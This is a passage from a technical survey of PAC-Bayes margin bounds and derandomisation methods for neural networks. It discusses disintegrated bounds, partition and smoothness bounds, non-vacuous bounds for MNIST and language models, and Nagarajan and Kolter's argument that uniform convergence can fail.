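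The bound applies to pairs of judgements, one that agrees with the human label and one that doesn't. A pair's margin is the confidence in the first judgement minus the confidence in the second. Under the usual γ/4 condition on the confidence scores, the proof of the general lemma also works for pairs instead of examples. The probability of ranking a pair wrongly is at most the share of training pairs with a margin below γ, plus the complexity term of the 2017 theorem with m as the number of pairs. The proof could allow more noise, because the last step of the network is a sigmoid with a slope of at most 1/4. The value before the sigmoid can move by γ instead of γ/4, so the KL divergence would fall by a factor of 16.

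The theorem assumes independent pairs, but the experiments draw 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 examples, so each example appears in more than three pairs on average. Using each example only once would satisfy the assumption but leave at most 1,500 pairs.

The training method adds a penalty inspired by the bound and adjusts γ during training. With Mistral-7B as the judge on AlpacaEval, a set of instruction-following tasks, the same network wrongly ordered 38.7 per cent of test pairs without the penalty and 33.9 per cent with it. In a test on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a sequence of three judges had to reach 85 per cent agreement with humans. The share of successful runs rose from 37.9 to 51.6 per cent, still far below the 90 per cent that the testing procedure is meant to guarantee. The penalty uses the Frobenius norms of the layers instead of the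 bound's product of spectral norms, so these gains are evidence for the training method rather than for the bound.

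## Other ways to remove the randomness

The KL divergence is so large in a deep network mainly because the noise must be small enough to barely change the scores. Several methods replace the noisy predictor with a deterministic one without this requirement, or apply it to only part of the network.

### Keeping one noisy draw

The simplest method is to draw the noise once, add it to the weights and deploy the result. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and the draw v from Q,

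kl( L̂_0(v) ‖ L_0(v) ) ≤ ( ln(Q(v)/P(v)) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

The proof is shorter than that of the PAC-Bayes theorem. It starts by multiplying exp(m · kl(L̂_0(v)‖L_0(v))) by P(v)/Q(v) and averaging over v drawn from Q. The density of Q cancels, leaving an average over P whose mean over training sets is at most 2√m. Applying Markov's inequality jointly to the training set and the draw of v gives the result.

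Biggs and Guedj find bounds of this kind in a 2007 monograph by Catoni. Leblanc and Germain, in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (2025), also credit a 2007 paper by Blanchard and Fleuret. Viallard and colleagues named these bounds "disintegrated" in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), and later papers use that name.

The log ratio depends on the draw. For Gaussian noise its mean is the usual ‖w‖²/(2σ²) and its standard deviation is ‖w‖/σ, so at a mean of 50 most draws lie between 30 and 70. With m = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and no training mistakes, a draw at 50 has a bound of 0.12 per cent and a draw at 70 has one of 0.16 per cent. Hölder's inequality gives a version whose complexity term is the same for every draw:

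kl( L̂_0(v) ‖ L_0(v) ) ≤ ( ‖w‖²/σ² + 3 ln(2/δ) + ln(2√m) ) / m

In the same example, this bound is 0.23 per cent.

We don't need a perturbation condition, because harmful noise raises the training error of v, which we can measure. But the guarantee covers v, not the trained weights w, and Lemire Paquin and colleagues object that it also depends on which v we happen to draw. It also no longer covers every posterior at once. We have to fix the rule that turns a training set into Q, so we need a union bound if we try several noise levels or redraw until v looks good.

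### From the average error to the error of one classifier

Leblanc and Germain start from an identity that holds for any fixed classifier h. Let G be the average true error of the randomised predictor. Let r₁ be its average error rate on the examples that h gets wrong, and r₀ its rate on those that h gets right. Then G = r₁L_0(h) + r₀(1 − L_0(h)), and if r₁ and r₀ differ,

L_0(h) = (G − r₀)/(r₁ − r₀)

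A PAC-Bayes theorem bounds G from above, so lower bounds on r₁ and r₀ are enough to bound L_0(h). If h is the majority vote of Q, then r₁ is at least 1/2 and r₀ is at least 0, which gives the familiar factor of 2.

The three-margin argument has the same structure. The noisy predictor counts as wrong whenever its margin is at most γ/2. Under the pointwise condition, r₁ is at least 1 − ε, so the factor is close to 1 instead of 2. The perturbation condition is one way to guarantee that noisy copies of w fail where w fails.

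Leblanc and Germain reduce the factor of 2 in another way when the vote has finitely many members. Suppose three voters have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The vote errs when voters with at least half of the total weight are wrong, but no group of voters has a weight of exactly 0.5. The lightest group that can outvote the rest has weight 0.6, so r₁ is at least 0.6 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.67. In general, the lower bound on r₁ is the weight of the heavier group when the weights are split into two groups as evenly as possible. Finding this split is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, but existing solvers handle the cases Leblanc and Germain need.

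With many voters, some split is usually almost even, and the factor returns to nearly 2. After training, Leblanc and Germain therefore adjust the weights to make them less even, by setting small weights to zero, raising the largest and lowering the smallest. They tested the method on twelve data sets, with votes of single-feature threshold rules for two-class tasks and random forests of 200 trees for the others. The table compares some of their results with those from the factor-2 bound, in per cent:

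| Data set | Factor-2 bound | Test error | Partition bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSH | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| SVMG | 17.4 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| SENSOR | 16.8 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | 26.9 | 8.0 | 23.6 | 22.6 |

The partition bound was at least as good as every alternative on all twelve data sets. On MUSH and SVMG it is exactly half of the factor-2 bound, which suggests that r₁ is about 1, so that a single threshold rule has nearly all the weight and there is hardly any randomness to remove. On MNIST the partition bound is lower, but it comes with almost three times the test error. A different posterior, which draws whole sets of voting weights from a Dirichlet distribution instead of single voters, gave a bound of 31.3 per cent on MNIST with a test error of 4.3 per cent. The SENSOR result also uses this posterior, and there both the bound and the test error improved.

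Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work. The identity still applies to them, but using it requires a lower bound on r₁ that holds for weights chosen after seeing the data, and such a bound again requires some form of stability.

### Fixing only the last layer

Biggs and Guedj also consider removing only part of the randomness. Their predictor is w·φ(x), where w is a fixed last layer and φ is a random feature map with outputs of length at most 1. For example, φ could be the earlier layers of a network with Gaussian noise in their weights and a bounded activation function at the end.

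The proof adds noise to w as usual, but compares the noisy and fixed versions of w on the same draw of φ. Only the noise in w can then separate their outputs, so the features don't have to be stable at all. The result is their soft-margin bound for linear predictors with one change:

Δ = 2 ln(2/δ) + (9/γ²) ln m + 2KL(Q_φ‖P_φ)

where P_φ and Q_φ are the prior and posterior over feature maps. The training margin loss is now an average over draws of φ. If the features are random but do not depend on the training data, the last term is zero. Otherwise, the earlier layers add the same KL divergence as in an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, and the predictions remain random.

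### A network that equals its own noisy average

Noisy copies of a deep network don't usually average out to the network itself. Biggs and Guedj avoid this problem by choosing a network that is exactly such an average. It has one hidden layer of K units:

F(x) = V erf( Ux/(√2‖x‖) )

The error function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, much like tanh. If a unit's weights are drawn from a Gaussian with mean U_k and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its input x, its average output is exactly erf(U_k·x/(√2‖x‖)).

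The proof approximates F by sampling, as Schapire and colleagues did for votes. Each sample picks a hidden unit at random, draws its input weights from the Gaussian, and replaces its output weights with random signs whose averages are V_ik/V∞, where V∞ is the largest absolute entry of V. The average of N samples, multiplied by V∞K, approximates F. To keep the probability of a harmful deviation at about 1/m, the proof uses

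N ≈ 16(V∞K/γ)² ln m

(With several classes, the 16 should be 32, as before.) Multiplying N by the KL divergence of one sample gives the bound

L_0(F) ≤ L̂_γ(F) + Õ( (√K/(γ√m)) (V∞‖U − U⁰‖_F + ‖V‖_F) )

where U⁰ can be the initial weights. No product of spectral norms appears, but N can be large. With m = 60,000 and a margin of a tenth of V∞K, it is about 17,600. If each unit's incoming weights moved a distance of 1 during training, the hidden layer alone would contribute 8,800 to the KL divergence.

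Despite the factor √K, a wider network has a worse bound only if its margin per unit is smaller. For example, duplicating every hidden unit doubles the scores and the squared norms, and the bound stays the same.

Biggs and Guedj tested this on MNIST with widths from 50 to 800, five learning rates and training sets of 7,500 to 60,000 images. They trained all the networks to the same cross-entropy and chose γ so that 20 per cent of the training images had margins below γ. For pairs of networks that differed in one setting, they checked whether the complexity term and the gap between training and test error moved in opposite directions, which would happen half of the time by chance. In the second version of the network, three ReLU layers with Gaussian noise come before the erf layer.

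| Setting that changes | Wrong direction, erf network | Wrong direction, with random ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | 0% | 0% |
| Learning rate | 56% | 49% |
| Width | 90% | 46% |

The success with training-set size is weak evidence, because the complexity term contains 1/√m and so falls with more data unless the norms or margins offset this. For width, the erf network's complexity term was almost always wrong, so the margin per unit must have shrunk considerably in wider networks. The second version did better on width, but Biggs and Guedj warn that this estimate may be noisy, since the gap hardly depended on width. They also set the noise so that the random layers always added 0.5 to the bound. The margin loss added another 0.2, so the bound could not fall below 70 per cent.

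### Smoothness instead of margins

Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep the whole network fixed but replace the margin loss with a smooth one. Let F(w) be the average of this loss on the distribution and F̂(w) its average on the training set. The difference between the loss at w and the average loss of its noisy copies,

J(w) = F(w) − E_u[F(w + u)]

is called the Jensen gap. Let Ĵ(w) be the same quantity on the training set. Adding the gaps to an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound gives

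F(w) ≤ F̂(w) + ( J(w) − Ĵ(w) ) + complexity term

If the loss is convex in the weights, J(w) is never positive, so the bound for the noisy predictor also applies to w. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so they need a further argument. Margin proofs avoid the two corrections J(w) and Ĵ(w). Lemire Paquin and colleagues need only the difference between the corrections to be small, and they bound it through the Rademacher complexity of the Jensen gap.

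Their main theorem for bounded losses takes weights of length at most W and a loss between 0 and a. The loss may change at most ℓ times as fast as the scores, and its gradient at most β times as fast. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such w satisfy

F(w) ≤ F̂(w) + (2cWσ/√m) √(β²D₁ + ℓ²D₂) + 8σ²g √(2 ln(8/δ)/m) + a√( (KL + ln(2m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

Here c is a constant and σ²g bounds the absolute Jensen gap for any example. D₁ and D₂ measure the first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, averaged over the training inputs. More noise lowers the KL divergence but raises the two middle terms. The scores must be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. D₁ and D₂ also involve the worst case over all weight vectors of length at most W.

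For the bound to apply to the true error, the loss must be at least 1 on every mistake. For two classes, the loss 2/(1 + e^(τ·margin)) works. It is close to zero only when the margin is several times 1/τ, so small margins still add to the loss, and 1/τ acts much like γ. A larger τ allows smaller margins but increases β in proportion to τ².

We can compare the two methods on the linear example from the first section, where w has length 10, inputs have length 1, and all 50,000 training examples have a margin of 2. With τ = 2 and σ = 0.6, the smoothness bound is 17 per cent. A version based on the binary KL divergence gives about 10 per cent with τ = 3 and σ = 0.3, and the simplified hard-margin formula of Biggs and Guedj gives 4.3 per cent.

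Lemire Paquin and colleagues claim that their smoothness bound has an advantage over margin bounds because gradient descent can minimise the loss in the theorem directly. But when they compared the methods on the erf network, they trained it with cross-entropy and used a sigmoid loss for the bound. At the true sample size of 60,000, both bounds equalled 1. To see how the bounds vary with the width K, they put a fictitious sample size of 10¹¹ into the formulas. At two learning rates, the margin bound grew as K^0.76 and K^0.46 and the smoothness bound as K^0.27 and K^0.38, while the test error fell slightly. They also replaced the worst-case derivatives with the largest values seen in training, so these figures are not guarantees even at the fictitious sample size.

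The derivative terms were more useful as a training penalty. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096 images, penalising a rough estimate of them raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer network from 78.8 to as much as 81.7 per cent. The estimate uses only the current weights, so this result does not depend on the theorem being tight.

### Bounded derivatives with margins

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, combine smoothness with margins. They assume that, for all inputs and all weights, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has length at most g₁ and the matrix of second derivatives has spectral norm at most g₂. A Taylor expansion then splits the effect of the noise into a linear part, with standard deviation at most σg₁, and a quadratic part limited by g₂. This gives pointwise stability, and for one choice of constants their argument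 leads to

L_0(w) ≤ 1.39 L̂_γ(w) + 2(KL + ln(1/δ))/m + 9.5 e^(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ))

where c₁ and c₂ depend on σ and the derivative limits. (The printed theorem has half of this KL term, but the preceding steps do not support that.)

The noise can vary between weights, with less added where the training loss curves sharply. The KL divergence then exceeds the usual ‖w − w⁰‖²/(2σ²) only because of weights whose curvature is above 1/σ², and Banerjee and colleagues found few such weights. For ReLU networks, they treat the active units on each input as a linear network and require an additional margin, which depends on the length of the weight vector, to allow for units that switch on or off.

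Biggs and Guedj object that the assumption is strong, that nobody can evaluate the bound, and that it does not decrease with m. The exponential term causes the last problem, and making σ proportional to 1/√(ln m), as in their own bound for linear predictors, seems to fix it.

The assumption is harder to justify. Even the two-layer linear network w₂w₁x has the gradient (w₂x, w₁x), whose length grows without limit as the weights grow. With three layers, the second derivatives are unbounded too. Restricting the weights to a bounded region would bound the derivatives, but those bounds would again involve products of layer norms. Banerjee and colleagues describe their bounds as non-vacuous, but without values for g₁ and g₂, the exponential term could be any size.

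### The routes side by side

| Route | What it assumes | Predictor it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | Noise rarely moves the scores by a set fraction of γ | Fixed weights w | Small margins count as errors, and sensitive networks have a large KL divergence |
| Single draw | A rule for Q fixed in advance | One noisy copy of w | The noise stays in the deployed weights |
| Error identity | A lower bound on how often noisy predictors fail where the fixed one fails | Any fixed classifier, so far mainly majority votes | A factor of up to 2, or uneven voting weights |
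| Partial derandomisation | Stability in the last layer or two | Fixed last layers on random features | Predictions remain random |
| Jensen gap | A smooth loss and a smooth network | Fixed weights w | Worst-case derivative terms |
| Bounded derivatives | Limits on first and second derivatives for all weights | Fixed weights w | Unknown constants and a term without m |

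## How large the bounds are and whether they track test error

A bound on the true error can be useful in two ways, and it can be useful in one without the other. If its value is well below 1, it is a guarantee. If it rises and falls with the test error as we change the network or the training set, it may help explain why some networks do better than others, even when its value is in the billions.

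### Numerical bounds for noisy networks

*(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. The networks were trained on 100 examples of a synthetic task, in which only one of 25 inputs carried information about the label, and 200 examples from ADULT, a set of census records. For each weight, Langford and Caruana searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by 5 percentage points on the synthetic task and 1 on ADULT. They then scaled down all the noise levels together until adding noise to every weight at once lowered accuracy by no more than the same amount, and applied the binary PAC-Bayes theorem.

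The resulting bounds were below 1 and 100 to 1,000 times smaller than a margin bound for the same networks without noise. Where the margin bound was 100, lowering it to 1 would have taken 10,000 times as many examples. The comparison is rough because the margin bound's theorem doesn't specify a constant.

Testing one weight at a time doesn't work in a large network, where most single weights hardly affect the training error. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead used gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, adjusting the centre of Q and the noise level of every weight. They started from networks trained on 55,000 MNIST images, with the ten digits merged into two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9), and centred the prior at the random initial weights. Their bounds hold with probability 0.965:

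| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Bound, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | Test error, original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 17.9% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 20.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
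| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | vacuous | 50.3% | 50.8% |

The bounds are about five to six times the test error of the noisy networks, but they are real guarantees for networks with many more weights than training examples. In the first row, the KL divergence is only about 0.01 per weight. If the divergence were spread evenly, the noise in each weight would have a standard deviation about 90 per cent as large as the prior's, so the training data hardly restrict most weights.

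By contrast, the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues gave a KL divergence of 1.35 billion for the earlier example network, which has only 30,000 weights. Their theorem requires noise small enough to leave every score almost unchanged on every possible input. Dziugaite and Roy can use much more noise because they limit it only by its measured effect on the training error, which rose from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent in the first network. The binary theorem also makes the bound smaller. With the same KL divergence and training error, the square-root theorem from the first section would give a bound of 89 per cent instead of 16.

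These guarantees do not apply to the original networks. Noise that causes mistakes on 2.8 per cent of the training images probably doesn't meet the general lemma's perturbation condition. Even if it did, a KL divergence of 5,144 would make the lemma's printed bound vacuous. The version that uses the binary theorem would give a bound of 17 per cent if there were no margin errors.

Two other methods from the previous section give deterministic predictors. The majority vote of the noisy networks has a bound of twice the values in the table, or 32 to 45 per cent. A single noisy draw has roughly the same bound as in the table, provided we fixed the whole procedure in advance. But neither predictor is the network that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that returning to a deterministic network may require additional structure.

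### Margin bounds for fixed networks

Dziugaite and Roy also computed a margin bound for a fixed network with 600 hidden units on the same task. It uses the path norm, which for one hidden layer multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. To make the test as favourable as they could, they started from unusually small weights and chose the best margin level without adding the correction that this choice requires. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the training data, before the training error had fallen much below that of guessing. Penalising the path norm kept the bound below 1 only when the penalty was so strong that the training error stayed at about 20 to 30 per cent.

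Bounds based on spectral norms are no better. In Nagarajan and Kolter's depth experiments, dB√h ∏‖W_i‖₂/(γ√m) is roughly 100 to 10,000, without including the ratio of the Frobenius to the spectral norms, the constants or the logarithms.

### Larger networks and language models

*Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2019) reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained their bounds on a simplified MNIST and were unable to scale them up to larger problems. The next advance came from compressing the network, which lowers the KL divergence. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used compression to obtain bounds for ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019). Their guarantee covers the compressed network with noise added to it, not the original network.

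Compression also made bounds for large language models possible. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 849 million parameters but let the weights vary in only a few directions, so a short code could describe each trained model. Their bounds treat each document as one example. Later that year, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* used tokens as the examples instead. Tokens are the word fragments that a model predicts one at a time. A training set has far more tokens than documents, and the new bounds covered versions of LLaMA2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were quantised to store the weights with fewer bits.

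*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose parameter count grows in proportion to the number of training tokens. Its bound on the gap between training and true loss shrinks for larger models, partly because their loss varies less from token to token and partly because quantisation introduces less error. All three papers bound the loss in predicting text, so a low bound does not guarantee that a model's answers are correct.

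The language-model guarantees rely on a short description of the model and do not use the margin. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also gives bounds for trained models without modifying them. PAC-Bayes margin bounds have not matched these results, and the one that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested on MNIST was still vacuous.

### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

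A bound below 1 can still rank networks in the wrong order. Dziugaite and Roy's table includes six networks trained on true labels. In two of the 15 possible pairs, the original networks have equal test errors. In ten of the other 13, the network with the larger bound has the smaller test error. This is weak evidence because the test errors differ by at most half a percentage point, but the bounds don't explain why the deepest network did best. The bounds do distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones.

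Langford and Caruana had slightly more success in predicting when to stop training. On both tasks, the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic task and 18,000 on ADULT. The margin bound for the fixed network had no minimum.

The most troubling result for margin bounds is that they can grow with the training set even as test error falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, updating the weights after every image, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training images, while the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as m^0.68.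 With ten times as much data, test error falls by about 63 per cent, but the bounds become nearly five times as large.

The formulas still contain 1/√m, but the norms together grow fast enough with m to outweigh it. The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to m, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as m^0.4. A better centre for the prior would probably not fix this, because networks that started from the same initial weights but trained on different samples also ended up further apart as m grew. Larger values of γ did not fix it either. Larger batches did improve the dependence on m, so the problem depends partly on the training method.

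In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on small colour images, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size. They tested whether ranking the networks by each of more than 40 measures gave the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test error, including when only one setting changed. Many norm-based measures did poorly, and some tended to reverse the order. Measures based on sensitivity to weight noise, including some taken from PAC-Bayes bounds, were among the best.

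Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) revisited these comparisons in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, but judged each measure by its worst performance across different kinds of change to the training setup. By this standard, no measure did better than chance. Even measures that did well on average predicted the wrong direction every time for some kind of change. The misleading results for width in the previous section's erf network are a similar case.

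In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) measured sensitivity to weight noise in image and language models, adjusting for the size of the weights. Many of the models were transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The sensitivity measures did not correlate well with generalisation. They mostly tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which sometimes helps generalisation and sometimes harms it. This is further evidence against sensitivity as a general predictor of test error, although a bound that contains a poor predictor can still be valid.

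### Rescaling the layers

A more basic problem with sensitivity to noise is that one can also make a ReLU network much more sensitive to weight noise without changing any of its outputs, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In the network w₂φ(w₁x) with input 1 and both weights equal to 1, noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each weight changes the output by about 0.14. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise then changes the output by about 1.

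To bring the change back to 0.14, we would need to make the noise seven times smaller. With a prior centred at zero and as wide as the noise, the KL divergence would then rise from 100 to 250,000. The two networks differ in sensitivity but make identical predictions, so they do equally well on new data, and sensitivity therefore cannot explain generalisation.

The objection does not invalidate a bound that holds for every weight vector at once. All rescaled versions of a network have the same true error, so we can apply the bound to the version that gives the lowest value. Neyshabur and colleagues do this by giving every layer the same spectral norm before adding noise. Their final formula has the same value for both versions of the network above. They also note that sensitivity alone depends on scale, and that PAC-Bayes combines sensitivity with the norms of the weights.

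Their formula only handles the rescaling of whole layers, though. In a ReLU network, we can also multiply the incoming weights of a single hidden unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function. In the network φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), which has two hidden units, rescaling one unit this way raises the product of the spectral norms from 1.4 to 10, and the quantity Φ in the theorem from 6 to 203. As before, we can search over all such rescalings and report the smallest bound, because the theorem covers each of them.

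Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function either. Dziugaite and Roy show that if the prior treats all these equivalent networks alike, spreading the posterior over them can lower the KL divergence, but by at most the logarithm of their number. For a layer of 600 units, this limit is ln(600!), or about 3,240, which is large compared with the KL divergences in their table. They considered the calculation intractable, so they instead centred the prior at the random initial weights, which already favour one ordering of the units. This gave much better bounds than a prior centred at zero.

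### A task on which every such bound fails

Some margin bounds grow with m, perhaps only because they are poor bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the method used to derive such bounds can also be at fault, and they construct a task on which no refinement would help.

Each input has a signal part x₁ and a noise part x₂. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, and D is much larger than m. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step for each example, which gives

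w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σ y_i x₂ᵢ

where x₂ᵢ is the noise part of the i-th training example.

Let m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. On a fresh input, w₁ contributes 4 to the margin. The input's noise is unrelated to w₂, so w₂ adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier therefore makes about four mistakes per 100,000 fresh inputs. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's noise and adds about 32 to the 4 from w₁, so the margin is about 36.

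If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, w₂ contributes about −32 instead of 32. The margin is then about −28, and the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

The altered training set S′ has the same distribution as the original set S, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. This is a problem for uniform convergence, which bounds the gap between training error and true error for every predictor in a class at once. The bound may fail on a share δ of training sets, but S and S′ each fall into that share with probability at most δ, so for most draws the bound must hold on both. The classifier learned from S has an error of 1 on S′ and a true error near 0, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 1. Restricting the class to classifiers that the algorithm actually produces doesn't help, because this classifier is one of them.

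Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network classified each point by its sphere. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, the test error fell roughly as 1/√m. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even though each altered set was as likely to be drawn as the original.

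### Why PAC-Bayes margin bounds fail there too

In an appendix, Nagarajan and Kolter extend their result to derandomised PAC-Bayes bounds, including those that use margins. PAC-Bayes margin bounds only limit how far the true error can exceed the training loss, but the extension uses the binary theorem behind them, which limits the difference in both directions.

Let Q be the noisy posterior for the classifier learned from S, and let b be its average margin loss at level γ/2 over the data distribution. Let R be the right-hand side of the binary theorem, (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the theorem holds on both S and S′, and we can use the same Q on both.

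1. The unperturbed classifier is wrong on all of S′. By the perturbation condition, the noisy classifiers have margins below γ/2 there, so their margin loss on S′ is 1. The theorem then gives kl(1‖b) ≤ R, which means ln(1/b) ≤ R.
2. On S, the most favourable case is a training loss of zero. The bound on the true error is then 1 − e^(−R). By step 1, this is at least 1 − b.
3. The same bound also limits b, because the margin argument reaches the true error of the fixed classifier through the margin loss of the noisy ones. So it is at least b as well.

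The bound is therefore at least the larger of b and 1 − b, so no choice of prior, noise or γ can bring it below one half, the error rate of guessing. Under the pointwise condition, the small allowance ε changes this only slightly. If γ is small, b is close to 0 and the KL divergence must be huge. If γ is 30, the training margins of 36 are large enough, but fresh examples have margins of only about 4, so b is close to 1.

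The weight vector w has length about 6√m, while the training margin stays near 36. Dividing the margin by the lengths of w and the inputs gives a normalized margin γ that shrinks as 1/√m, so 1/(γ²m) stays at about 0.9 however large m becomes. The linear bound of Biggs and Guedj multiplies this term by at least 4 ln m, so it is always vacuous.

This argument does not cover bounds for noisy predictors, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy, because without a perturbation condition the noisy copies need not repeat the fixed classifier's mistakes on S′. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. They conjecture that ordinary deep networks resemble their example, with a simple overall decision boundary and many tiny irregularities around the training points. The two-sphere experiment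 supports this, but its task is artificial.

### Replies to the objection

Step 1 works because the noisy classifiers must resemble the fixed one even on S′. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, drop this requirement. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a different predictor that depends less on the training data, and use a separate argument to relate its error to that of the original. If h is the original and g the surrogate, then

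L_0(h) − L̂_0(h) = (L_0(h) − L_0(g)) + (L_0(g) − L̂_0(g)) + (L̂_0(g) − L̂_0(h))

and only the middle difference needs uniform convergence. The other two don't have to be small for every possible training set.

They illustrate this with inputs of 2d random bits, labeled by whether more than half of the bits are 1. Their learning algorithm classifies every input correctly except the training inputs with every bit flipped. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, its true error is negligible. But it misclassifies every flipped input, so uniform convergence fails.

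To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues forget the first k bits of every training input and average over classifiers trained with those bits redrawn at random. The average true error, taken over training sets, stays the same. The surrogate rarely fails on the opposites, because the redrawn bits would have to match the forgotten ones, which happens with a probability of only 2^(−k). For m examples, their bound on the average gap between true and training error is

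(m − 1)2^(−2d) + 2√(ln 2) · √( m((2d − k)m + 1) ) · 2^(−k)

With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, the bound is vacuous if we forget 10 bits of each input and about 1.4 per cent if we forget 20.

So uniform convergence can be part of an explanation even where applying it directly fails. But this surrogate requires redrawing part of the training data from its true distribution, which is easy when the data are random bits but hard when they are photographs. The result also bounds an average over training sets, whereas a PAC-Bayes margin bound is a guarantee computable from a single training set.

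*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) studies Nagarajan and Kolter's linear task and a task for two-layer networks. If the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible has almost no test error, while a classifier with half that margin can have a high test error. This is a problem for any bound proportional to 1/γ², which only becomes four times as large when the margin γ halves. If the classifier with half the margin is wrong half the time, a valid bound of this kind must be at least one eighth for the classifier with the largest margin, even if that classifier makes almost no mistakes. The paper's proof uses how close the margin is to the maximum, which does not appear in the usual margin bounds.
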